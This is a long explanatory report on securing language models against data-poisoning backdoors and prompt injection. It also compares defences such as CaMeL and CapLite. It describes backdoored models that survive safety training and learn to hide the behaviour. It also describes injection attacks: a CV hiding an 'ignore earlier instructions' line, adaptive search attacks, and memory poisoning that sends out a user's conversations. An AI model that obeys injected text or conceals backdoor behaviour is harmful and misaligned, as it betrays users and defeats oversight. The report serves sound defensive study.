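Staged updates carry over less well to machine learning. Software companies often release an update to a few machines first and reverse it if something breaks. Papernot's equivalent, comparing a candidate model with the current one on held-out data, can catch poison that makes the model worse in general. It will probably miss a backdoor, since the held-out data doesn't contain the trigger. The fine-tuned models that Souly and colleagues poisoned did about as well as clean ones on standard tests. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* reports that backdoored models were about as accurate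 as clean ones on three of four tests. On the fourth, they ranged from 7.5 points worse to 10 points better, which is too erratic to be used to detect a backdoor.

### When nobody can find the backdoor

Better tests might not solve this. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a dishonest company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model, then secretly sells applicants a service that changes a few digits of their applications to guarantee approval. The paper proves that the company can hide this backdoor in two ways.

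- *From anyone who can only query the model.* The company adds a component that checks whether certain digits of the application form a valid digital signature on the rest, and changes the decision if they do. Only the holder of the secret key can produce such a signature. Without it, finding even one application on which the altered model differs from the original would mean forging a signature. This works for any model, but someone who examined the parameters might notice the component.
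- *From anyone who has the parameters and the training data.* The company runs the agreed training program honestly on the agreed data and rigs only the random numbers that the program starts from. Telling the result from a clean model would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. The team prove this only for some simple kinds of model, which don't include modern language models.

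No feasible amount of testing can assure the bank that a model of these kinds is clean. But the theorem assumes a dishonest trainer, and a customer who buys a conventional program from a dishonest supplier is not much better off. The bank could supply the random numbers itself and demand a mathematical proof that the company followed the training program, although producing the proof would take considerably more computation than the training.

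An attacker who can only contribute data can't hide a backdoor this well. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker whose secret rule for recognising triggers reaches the model only through the labels on his examples. If training on those examples makes the model follow the rule on new inputs, the model has learned the rule from them, and a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. The attacker therefore can't implant a rule that is too hard for this defender to learn.

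Kaneko tested this on four language models, using lists of sixteen numbers as inputs. When the secret rule depended on one position in the list, the backdoored models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule depended on secret weights for all sixteen numbers, neither the models nor the defenders did better than guessing.

The hard part for the defender is getting the examples. A developer may suspect that 250 documents in a web-sized collection contain a trigger, but has no labelled set to learn from. Kaneko also tried a program that searches a backdoored model for likely triggers. It gave usable examples when the trigger required up to eight phrases to appear together, but most attempts failed when it required ten. Even this search required knowing which malicious output to look for.

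Failing to detect a backdoor doesn't rule out removing it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare removal to washing your hands, which gets rid of germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. Their method builds on an old trick for using an unreliable program safely. Suppose a program that adds numbers is wrong on 15% of inputs, and an attacker may know which ones. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and has the program calculate:

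(x + u) + (y − u)

Each of the three calculations uses numbers the attacker couldn't predict, so the answer is right at least 0.85³ = 61% of the time. Repeating this 101 times, with a new u each time, and taking the most common answer reduces the chance of an error to about 1%.

The trick works because addition has a known structure that lets the user replace one question with several random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for models when the correct answers nearly follow certain mathematical forms, such as a linear function or a polynomial. Nobody knows a comparable formula for deciding whether a photograph shows a stop sign, so people cannot yet use this method on most of the models they want to clean.

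### Retrain, repair or withdraw

Developers mostly have to choose among less certain remedies. One is retraining from scratch without the bad data, which *Delta-Influence* (2024) describes as the ideal result and which researchers use as the standard for judging the others. Retraining works only if the developer finds the bad data. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) points out that any poison he misses can put the backdoor into the new model. The results of Souly and colleagues suggest that the more documents an attacker plants, the larger the share a filter must catch. Attacks with 100 poisoned documents failed in their experiments. To get down to that number, a filter must catch 80% of the poison if the attacker planted 500 documents and 96% if he planted 2,500.

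Fine-tuning on clean data costs much less than retraining, but the evidence on whether it works is mixed. The Decoder's *AI safety alignment can make language models more deceptive, says Anthropic study* describes language models with deliberately planted backdoors that survived standard safety training. One form of that training, adversarial training, taught the models to hide the behaviour. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text weakened a backdoor slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. A press account, *AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents*, reports a faster result: 50 to 100 examples of how to ignore the trigger greatly weakened a backdoor, and 2,000 almost removed it. However, a developer must already know the trigger to write those examples.

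Results on small image classifiers vary just as widely. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) found that fine-tuning removed the backdoor from 11 of 11 models in one experimental setup and from 1 of 8 in another. They also applied eight removal methods to models with almost no poison in them, because a developer who can't detect a backdoor may well treat a clean model. Seven of the methods lowered accuracy by 0.13 to 5.70 percentage points, and the eighth ruined the model.

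Unlearning methods try to remove the influence of particular examples without full retraining. Schoepf and Foster designed one for developers who have found only part of the poison. It reduced accuracy by 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68% for an earlier method. *MUBox* (2025) found that even when a model's owners had identified the poison, the effectiveness of unlearning varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack. Attackers can also target the recovery itself. *Hard to Forget* (2021) shows that a user can submit records chosen to make their later deletion slow.

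The closest thing to restoring a backup is to replace the poisoned model with an older one, which means losing the newer model's revenue. This works only if the older model was trained before the poison entered the data, and a poisoned page may have been in public datasets for years. If the developer has published the newer model's parameters, they can't recall other people's copies.

### The attacker's outlay and the retraining bill

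Take the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens. A common estimate of the computation needed for training is six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (260 × 10⁹) = about 2 × 10²² operations

Suppose a rented processor performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. Retraining would take about 14,000 processor-hours and cost $28,000. Suppose also that the attacker can place his 250 documents for $60, the price Carlini and colleagues found for images. The defender would then pay more than 450 times as much as the attacker. A model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much text, would cost $2.8 million to retrain. The attacker would still pay $60 if 250 documents were enough at that size, which the study didn't test.

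Under Lampson's rule, the risk depends on how often the developer will have to pay for retraining, not on this ratio. A brick costs far less than a shop window, but shopkeepers still use glass because few people throw bricks. If the chance of a poisoning that forces the developer to retrain is 1% a year, the risk is $280 a year for the smaller model and $28,000 for the larger one. Provenance checks that cost $10,000 a year and halve that chance would save $140 a year on the smaller model and $14,000 on the larger one, so they are worth buying only for the larger model.

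These figures assume that retraining works the first time. If the filter leaves enough poison to restore the backdoor in half of all attempts, the developer will train twice on average, and the risk doubles. The figures also leave out any harm the backdoor does before the developer finds it, which could far exceed the cost of computing if the model is a safety classifier. The 1% is the hardest number to check, because a developer who has never had to retrain may still be running a model with a backdoor that nobody has used yet.

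## Prompt injection compared with SQL injection

An attacker who can't poison a model's training data can still try prompt injection, by hiding instructions in text that the model will read once deployed. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in a post of 8 December 2025 that developers may never be able to remove this flaw from language models. In the post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, he warned against the expectation, held by many web developers, that it can be solved much as they solved SQL injection, a similar problem with databases. His post is the clearest official claim that securing these systems differs in kind from classical security.

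### How a parameterised query works

SQL is the language that most programs use to query databases. Suppose a shop's website has a box where customers type an order code, and the programmer builds each query by pasting the code between two quotation marks:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE code = 'K4471'`

This asks for the order with the code K4471. An attacker types `x' OR '1'='1` into the box instead, and the query becomes:

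`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE code = 'x' OR '1'='1'`

The attacker's first quotation mark closes the code early, so the database parses the rest of his text as part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, the condition is true for every order, so the attacker receives them all.

With a parameterised query, the programmer sends the command with a placeholder in it and sends the customer's text separately:

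`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE code = ?`

The database interprets the command before it handles the customer's text, which it then uses only as a value to compare. If the attacker tries the same trick, the database looks for an order whose code is literally `x' OR '1'='1` and finds none. Rewording the input won't help, because the database has already interpreted the command. The fix costs almost nothing, and honest customers don't notice it. Even so, David C says that SQL injection, first described in the 1990s, peaked around 2010, and that it took a decade of break-ins before better defaults made it rare.

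### One stream of tokens

David C illustrates prompt injection with a recruiter's system that gives a language model a prompt containing instructions to score whether a CV meets the job's requirements, followed by the CV. One candidate has hidden a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve him for interview. The recruiter can't see the line, but the model processes it with the rest of the prompt and may follow it.

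The model has no equivalent of the placeholder. The recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV arrive as a single sequence of tokens, and the model only calculates which token is likely to come next. Any separation between instructions and data therefore has to be added. David C mostly hedges, writing that it is "very possible" that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection, though at one point he says flatly that the risk can't be mitigated.

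The premise is true of current models, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it alone. An ordinary computer also stores programs and data side by side, as the same kind of numbers. Modern processors label regions of memory and do not run anything in a region labelled as data. A developer can label the CV as data too. But the processor follows a fixed rule that no data can change, whereas a language model handles the label in the same learned calculation as the CV, so something in the CV may outweigh the label. It will take experiments to find out whether training can make the label dependable.

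### The confused deputy

David C would prefer developers to think of prompt injection as a confused deputy problem, in which someone induces a program to misuse its privileges on their behalf. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Users could run a compiler there and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators had given it permission to write to that directory, which also held the company's billing records. A user named the billing file to receive his debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

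The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did. Hardy argues that the problem arose because the compiler held authority from two sources, the user and the operators, and could not indicate which one it was using. Checking the file name would not have solved this, because users sometimes had good reasons to write to other directories and the list of sensitive files kept growing. His remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The user has to supply a capability for the output file and can only supply one he already has. UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy* describes a Unix version, in which the program that launches the compiler opens the debugging file with its own limited permissions and passes the open file to the compiler.

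David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because this remedy doesn't fully work for them. In Hardy's repaired compiler, the code specifies which capability goes with which output, but a language model has no such code. Suppose an email assistant has permission to delete messages because its owner sometimes wants that. Whether it deletes a message depends on input that mixes the owner's words with strangers' words. Capabilities would keep it away from the payroll system, but they wouldn't stop it from deleting an email at a stranger's request.

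Lampson's list of vulnerabilities already included this threat, in the form of gullible programs that take instructions from bad agents. W. Olin Sibert, in an early paper on malicious data, distinguished features that deliberately treat data as instructions from flaws that let data act as instructions against the designer's intentions. SQL injection exploits a flaw, which programmers could fix without removing anything users wanted. Prompt injection exploits the feature people want most in a language model, its ability to follow instructions in ordinary text. The disagreement is therefore about whether the classical remedy is available for prompt injection.

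### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Developers have tried several ways to create the separation inside the model. The simplest are to put delimiters around one kind of text or to repeat the user's request after the untrusted document so that the model still follows it. Another is to train the model to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the developer's and user's instructions above anything in a document. Developers can also add a detector, usually a smaller model that screens text for injections.

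Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve published defences, ten of them against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. Most of the designers had reported success rates near zero for the attacker, often after testing only a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr's team used attackers who adapted to each defence. Their attacks all repeated the same loop: propose a text, score the system's response, keep the most promising attempts and revise them. They used four kinds of attacker, choosing those most likely to work against each defence:

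- *Gradients.* This is the method used against image classifiers. The team found it unreliable for text and used it on only one defence.
- *Reinforcement learning.* The team trained an attacking model by rewarding its better attempts, with 32 sessions of five rounds for each target.
- *Search.* A language model rewrote earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries for each scenario.
- *People.* More than 500 contestants competed for $20,000 in prizes.

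The attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Attacks from a standard list had got past delimiters and repeated requests as little as 1% of the time, but the search attack succeeded in more than 95% of scenarios. Against a model that its developers had specifically trained to resist injection, the search raised the success rate from 2% to 96%. Successful searches rarely used the full query budget, and their median length was between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and the defence. At least one contestant broke each of the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the search attempted, while the search broke 69%.

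Some combinations of model and defense resisted the search attack better. It succeeded in 71% of scenarios against Gemini 2.5 Pro protected by a detector called PIGuard, but PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the system completed from 74% to 39%, a loss few buyers would accept. Delimiters seemed to help GPT-5 Mini, reducing the attack's success rate from 75% to 47%, although the team think a larger budget would overcome this defense too.

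These percentages count a scenario as broken if any of up to 800 attempts worked, and the attacker could see how the system responded each time. In the human competition, only 0.2% to 12% of single submissions got past the repeated request, depending on the model. A candidate who sends in one CV and never learns his score is closer to the single-attempt case, unless he can practise on the same model beforehand. Nasr and colleagues also left out designs such as CaMeL, which set the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because the attacks were bound to fail in most of their scenarios.

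### Lower rates in 2026

Several newer models resist much better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 3.2% succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. Unlike most real attackers, the contestants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. But successes came at a steady rate throughout the competition, so the contestants were not running out of ideas.

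The other results in the table below come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat's account of Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), and *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026). The tests differ too much to rank the models, except for the two tested on the Gray Swan benchmark.

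| Model | Attack | Attempts allowed | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Public competition | 1 | 0.5% | Dziemian and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Very strong attacks | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | On an agent operating a screen, without safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 / 15 | 0.2% / 2.0% | Schneier on Security |
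| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 20.0% | Schneier on Security |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Swarm of AI agents | 150 / 320 | 13% / 34% | Kurakin and colleagues |

The same model can look safe or unsafe depending on the strength of the attack, the number of attempts and the setting. A single very strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 nine times as often as a typical attempt in the competition. The success rate rose with more attempts, but more slowly than it would if each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance. In that case, an attacker would succeed 99% of the time within 100 tries. The measured figure was 63%, which suggests that almost all attacks fail in some scenarios and that attacks succeed quickly in others. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed in a constrained coding environment, although the same class of attack usually succeeded eventually when the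 model was operating a screen.

In the best result so far, which is Anthropic's own, no attack worked on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks the model will face, the true success rate of attacks could still be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Even that limit is optimistic, because attackers don't choose their attacks at random.

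Kurakin and colleagues show how quickly an attack success rate of zero can rise. They built 100 scenarios in which the attacker wants the agent to do something irrelevant but harmless, such as logging someone's blood pressure while booking a tutor, so that the model can't resist merely by recognising a harmful request. Sixteen attacking agents shared notes and had 20 attempts each. When smaller Gemini models ran these agents, Gemini 4 Argon resisted practically every attack for 150 queries. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked a copy of itself, it succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 queries and in 34 within 320. Three leading open-weight models resisted in only one scenario out of 100. The team had switched off Google's defences outside the model, and a harmless goal probably makes the attack easier, so 34% overstates the danger of a serious theft. But human attackers had almost stopped succeeding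 against recent Gemini models in Gray Swan's competition, and anyone relying on that result would have been overconfident.

Developers can also use strong attackers. OpenAI trained one by having it compete against the models it attacked, and *GPT-Red* (2026) claims that this made GPT-5.6 "highly robust". Attacks on Sol, the most capable version, still succeeded within 15 attempts 20% of the time on the Gray Swan benchmark.

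Low scores can also come from tests that end too soon. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark with an average attack success rate of 19.6%, reports a rate of only 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but notes that a spending limit cut that model's runs short. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), the strongest defences that relied on the model withstood 247 to 277 rounds of attack before they failed, so a tester who stopped after 200 rounds would have passed them. A filter on the system's output let no leaks through in 15,000 attacks.

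None of these results proves that a model can't separate instructions from data internally, and the falling attack success rates are some evidence that training helps. But a correctly written parameterised query prevents SQL injection however many times an attacker tries, and programmers can explain in advance why it does. Nobody has an equivalent reason for trusting a language model, however low its measured attack success rate. In that respect the NCSC is right about current models, although most ordinary software has no such guarantee either.

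### Which instructions should an assistant follow?

The policy for SQL is easy to state because a database never needs to run what a customer types into an order form. The policy for an assistant is harder to state because its owner often wants it to follow instructions it finds in documents. He may ask it to install a program using the steps on a web page, or to do whatever his manager requested in the latest email. An assistant that ignored all instructions in documents would be immune to injection but couldn't do either job. One that follows some of them has to judge which ones its owner would approve of, and nobody has written that policy in a form a machine could enforce.

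Nasr's team found that prompt injections often worked by presenting the attacker's task as a necessary step in the user's task. Kurakin and colleagues found that their strongest attacking model was particularly good at framing tasks this way.

Perfectly separating instructions from data wouldn't fully protect the recruiter. Suppose the candidate hides false qualifications in his CV, but no instructions. The model would correctly treat the qualifications as data and still give him a high score. Parameterised queries have the same limit, since they don't stop a database from storing false data.

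Often, though, the right policy is obvious to a person. In one of Dziemian's scenarios, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a spoofed marketing email causes the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. No user wants that, but developers lack a dependable mechanism inside the model to prevent it.

### Managing the remaining risk

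David C concludes that organisations should treat prompt injection as a residual risk that no product can remove. He tells them to be wary of vendors who claim to "stop" it, and of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can always reword the text. He advises developers to concentrate on limiting the damage with ordinary code that restricts what the system can do, whatever the model produces. He also recommends logging failed attempts to use tools, since an attacker will probably have to refine the attack, and the early failures may reveal it. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, it may be a bad use for a language model.

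AI developers have said much the same. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that no model is completely immune and that its goal was to make attacks "much harder, costlier, and more complex". According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

This is Lampson's position on locks, and his rule helps to decide which uses to decline. Suppose 100 candidates a year hide instructions in their CVs and 2% of them succeed. The company interviews two people it shouldn't, at perhaps $300 each, so the expected loss is $600 a year. If automatic screening saves more than that, the company should accept the risk. Deterrence may also work, because a CV names the candidate, who will probably lose his chance of the job if the recruiter finds the hidden text.

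Suppose the company also lets the same model pay invoices. If 100 fraudulent invoices a year contain hidden instructions, and if 2% of these succeed at a cost of $50,000 each, the expected loss is $100,000 a year. The senders may be anonymous and abroad, so they have less reason to fear punishment, and a few successes would encourage more of them to try. The company should have a person approve each payment, or not use the model for payments, unless automatic payment saves more than the fraud costs.

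## AI agents: enforcing security outside the model

A company that wants its model to pay invoices can let the model propose payments and have ordinary code decide which ones go through. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, argues that developers should build all agents this way, treating the model as an untrusted component and enforcing security around it, as an operating system does with the programs it runs. If this works, the flaw the NCSC described matters much less, because a confused model can't do anything the surrounding code forbids.

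### The model as an untrusted process

When a program tries to open a file, the core of the operating system, the kernel, checks the request and may refuse it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes the same check at an agent's *action boundary*, which is every interface through which the agent can reach something worth protecting, such as files, commands, network connections and its own stored memory. A reference monitor there compares each request with a policy set by the user, an administrator or the developer, and nothing the agent reads can expand what that policy allows.

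The trusted computing base then consists of the operating system, the sandbox, the policy and the monitor, but not the model. The security argument is the same whether the model requests a forbidden action because of a prompt injection, a mistake or a backdoor from its training. The trusted parts must also safely handle any input from the model, just as a kernel must safely handle any input from a hostile program.

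Two of the paper's five principles, least privilege and complete mediation, come directly from Saltzer and Schroeder. The others are:

- *Tamper resistance.* An attacker must not be able to change the trusted base. Many computers, for example, use hardware to verify the operating system before loading it.
- *Secure information flow.* Sensitive information must not reach anyone the policy doesn't authorise, even by an indirect route on which every single request was allowed.
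- *Human weak link.* Designers must plan for users who approve prompts they don't understand, administrators who set loose policies and developers who write bugs into the monitor.

### Eleven attacks on real agents

The paper applies these principles to eleven attacks that security researchers demonstrated on commercial agents. One targeted ChatGPT's Mac application, which keeps a long-term memory of the user's preferences. A web page or document with hidden instructions could make the application save the attacker's text in that memory. From then on, the application would send the user's conversations to a server the attacker controlled.

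The application violated three security principles. It trusted its memory, yet a stranger's document could write to it, which violates tamper resistance. It could contact any server, whether or not the user's request called for it, which violates least privilege. Private conversations then passed to an outsider, which violates secure information flow. Even with a model that was just as easy to fool, keeping outside text out of the memory would have prevented the attack from persisting into later conversations, and a short list of permitted servers would have stopped it from sending the data to the attacker.

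By the paper's count, information flow failed in all eleven attacks, least privilege in six, complete mediation in three, and tamper resistance and the human weak link in two each. (The count omits least privilege in the ChatGPT case, although the discussion includes it.) Some of the flaws were ordinary. One coding agent could edit the settings file that was supposed to restrict it. Another asked for approval before running most commands that could send data out, but its developers had mistakenly exempted one of them.

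This evidence is weaker than it looks. Ten of the eleven attacks come from the blog of one researcher, Johann Rehberger, who also co-wrote the paper by Christodorescu and colleagues in which the same eleven cases appear. Secure information flow is also such a broad principle that almost any successful prompt injection will violate it. Nobody rebuilt the agents to check whether the proposed defences would have stopped the attacks while leaving the agents useful.

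In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) ran 406 adversarial tasks on OpenClaw, an agent that runs continuously on a user's computer with access to files and passwords, and on two related platforms. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 70% of the time on OpenClaw and still succeeded 22% of the time on a hardened version, which reduced the rate partly by removing features that attackers could use. The rate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already near 22% on every platform, so hardening made almost no difference. Malicious plug-ins succeeded every time on the unhardened platforms, whichever model the agent used, because they run inside the agent's own software and bypass the model.

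### Deciding what to do before reading

Many agents run in a loop in which they read something, decide what to do next, and repeat. An injection can exploit this at every step. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways of restricting the loop. All six follow the rule that untrusted text the agent has read must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

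In the strictest pattern, the model only chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. A customer service bot built this way might link only to a customer's last order or to the password page. A looser pattern makes the agent commit to a plan before it reads any untrusted data. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, the agent decides before opening the calendar that it will read the calendar once and send one email to the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry can't add a recipient, but it can still change the email's contents. Another pattern gives each document to a separate model that can't take actions. If the recruiter processed CVs this way, a dishonest candidate could inflate his own score but not lower anyone else's.

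These patterns make agents more secure by limiting the tasks they can perform. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on today's language models.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, is meant to give up less. It extends a design with two language models that the programmer Simon Willison had proposed two years earlier. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. That text goes to a quarantined model, which has no tools. Willison (2025) acknowledges in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that his version had a gap. If the plan is to find Bob's address in some notes and send him a document, an injection in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, so the document goes to the attacker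 even though the plan hasn't changed.

### One email through CaMeL

CaMeL closes the gap by tracking where each value came from. In an example adapted from Willison, a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting.

1. *Plan.* The privileged model sees the request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python:

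```
message = get_last_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Which address is Bob's?", message)
send_email(to=address, text="Reminder: we meet tomorrow.")
```

2. *Fetch.* An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the first line. It attaches labels to the email that record its source and who may read it. Anyone can send the user an email, so it labels this one as untrusted.
3. *Extract.* The interpreter gives the email to the quarantined model, which has to reply with something in the form of an email address. The reply came from an untrusted email, so the interpreter labels the address as untrusted too.
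4. *Check.* Before running the last line, the interpreter calls a policy function, which examines the tool, its arguments and their labels. The policy might let the agent read any email but send messages only to addresses the user already trusts. If Bob's address is one of them, the reminder goes out. If it isn't, the interpreter can ask the user to approve it.

Suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The privileged model never receives it. The quarantined model may follow it but has no tool for forwarding anything. At most, it can return the stranger's address as Bob's, and the policy check then stops the reminder or refers it to the user.

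*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) states this kind of guarantee for a formal model of such systems, namely that changes to untrusted data cannot influence any value the system treats as trusted. Rewording the text doesn't help an attacker, because the guarantee doesn't depend on how a language model responds to it. CaMeL therefore has much of what makes a parameterised query safe, since it fixes the command before the data arrives.

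The guarantee assumes that the user's request is safe, but *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) points out that an attacker can trick a user into submitting a malicious one. The paper also describes leaks through side channels. If a program repeats a harmless web request a secret number of times, anyone who can see the server's log can learn that number by counting the requests. And if the policy asks the user to approve unfamiliar addresses, he may approve an attacker's. People who see too many approval prompts stop reading them, and Willison mentions an experienced security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

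### What the protection costs

Most tests of these designs use AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, messaging, banking and travel tasks. Tallam and Miller give 67% as an early figure for the share of tasks CaMeL completed. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a later test in which none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The rival design that the paper introduces, also called SecureClaw, completed 59.

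Planning is harder for CaMeL than for an ordinary agent because its planner must write code to process a tool's output before the tool returns any. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that CaMeL completed a reasonable share of tasks only when the tool descriptions fully specified the output format. Developers have to write these descriptions once for each set of tools.

The broadest comparison is *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026), which tested its own design against four others on AgentDojo. It used 15 open-weight models, 13 of which have 1.7 to 12 billion parameters, whereas the other four designs were built mainly for large commercial models. The table shows averages over the 15 models, with 13,935 attempted attacks on each design.

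| Design | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 2,322 (16.66%) | 59.4% | 50.2% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 676 (4.85%) | 43.8% | 40.6% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 435 (3.12%) | 40.1% | 35.7% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 214 (1.54%) | 35.7% | 34.9% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 20 (0.14%) | 24.9% | 27.2% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0 | 28.1% | 29.0% | 17,100 |

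In the four older designs, the agent's own model writes something that ordinary code then enforces. In Progent this is a list of permissions, in IPIGuard a graph of planned tool calls, and in DRIFT a planned sequence with a checklist. Attacks succeeded when the model wrote these too loosely. In CaMeL the model writes a program, and a badly written program usually fails to run. With one model, 68% of attempts produced no runnable program. CaMeL therefore tends to follow Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, since a mistake by the model usually leaves the user's task unfinished instead of letting an attack succeed.

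In CapLite, ordinary code, not the model, derives the policy from the tools' descriptions. The agent commits to its list of changes, such as emails to send or payments to make, before it reads any results. The code allows a change only if every value that determines whom or what it affects appears verbatim in the user's request. CapLite would stop the reminder to Bob and ask for confirmation, because the user never typed Bob's address. Such cases counted as failures in the tests. CapLite doesn't control the text of a message. The attack count also leaves out test cases in which the attacker only wanted to insert a sentence into the agent's final answer.

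The small models probably put CaMeL at a disadvantage. With the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, which nearly always wrote programs that ran, CaMeL completed 55.5% of tasks under attack, compared with 63.4% for the undefended agent. But across the 15 models, Xu and colleagues found no significant link between capability and how often a model's programs or policies failed, so a stronger model may not be enough for CaMeL to match the undefended agent.

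Dividing the tokens by the completion rate under attack gives about 56,000 tokens per completed task with no defence, 59,000 with CapLite and 344,000 with CaMeL. Other versions of CaMeL can have a lower relative overhead. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports a token overhead of 1.88 times the undefended agent's usage for a version that operates a computer through its screen.

Unfinished tasks may cost a company more than tokens do. Suppose a company gives its agent 10,000 tasks a year and saves $2 on each one it completes. At the table's rates for ordinary tasks, switching from no defence to CapLite would lose 3,130 completed tasks, or $6,260 a year. If 1% of the tasks contain an attack, about 16.7 attacks a year would succeed against the undefended agent. Under Lampson's rule, CapLite is worth using if a successful attack costs more than about $376 on average. An attack on an agent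 that pays invoices would probably cost that much, unlike an attack on one that sorts newsletters.

### A new policy for every task

Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, also argue that defending individual components is not enough, but they call the security challenges of agents "fundamentally different" from those of traditional software. One reason they give is that programmers decide in advance most of what traditional software will do, while an agent can decide as it runs. This makes it hard to specify what the monitor should enforce.

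A phone app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and the user can review them when installing it. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast this with a browser agent whose user asks it to add a comment to issue 745 in a project's list of problems, saying that the work is finished. The right policy lets the agent open the issue's page and write in the comment box, and forbids everything else. Nobody could have written that policy before the user made the request. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs to write. If issue 745 depends on another issue, a helpful agent would read that one too, although it learned of the second issue from text that a stranger may have written.

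A person or a program therefore has to translate each request into rules. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* says the rules should match the request on every action the agent might take, then explains why nobody can check this directly. A monitor cannot enforce a rule against sharing sensitive data until someone defines "sensitive". Ordinary language is ambiguous, so any automatic check of the translation will be uncertain. Developers would also need ways to limit how far the rules can depart from the request and to update the rules as the task changes.

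Progent's results show what can go wrong when a model does the translating. Its policies let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models and blocked 25% to 77% of the changes that agents tried to make under attack. CapLite avoids translation by applying one fixed rule to everything, which is partly why it finishes so few tasks.

Other policies concern the whole task. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security team's agent that must resolve or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes. CaMeL can't easily enforce this because it checks one tool call at a time. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes how actions that are each permissible can together leak data.

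Nikolaou and colleagues add a step that examines CaMeL's program before it runs. Their software converts the program into a finite set of states and checks every path through them against the policy. If a path breaks a rule, the software describes that path to the planning model, which tries again. The method rejects some safe programs because it assumes that a loop might repeat any number of times. Engineers have long used this technique, called model checking, on conventional systems. The technique applies here because CaMeL makes the agent write its plan as code, which other software can analyse far more easily than it can analyse the model.

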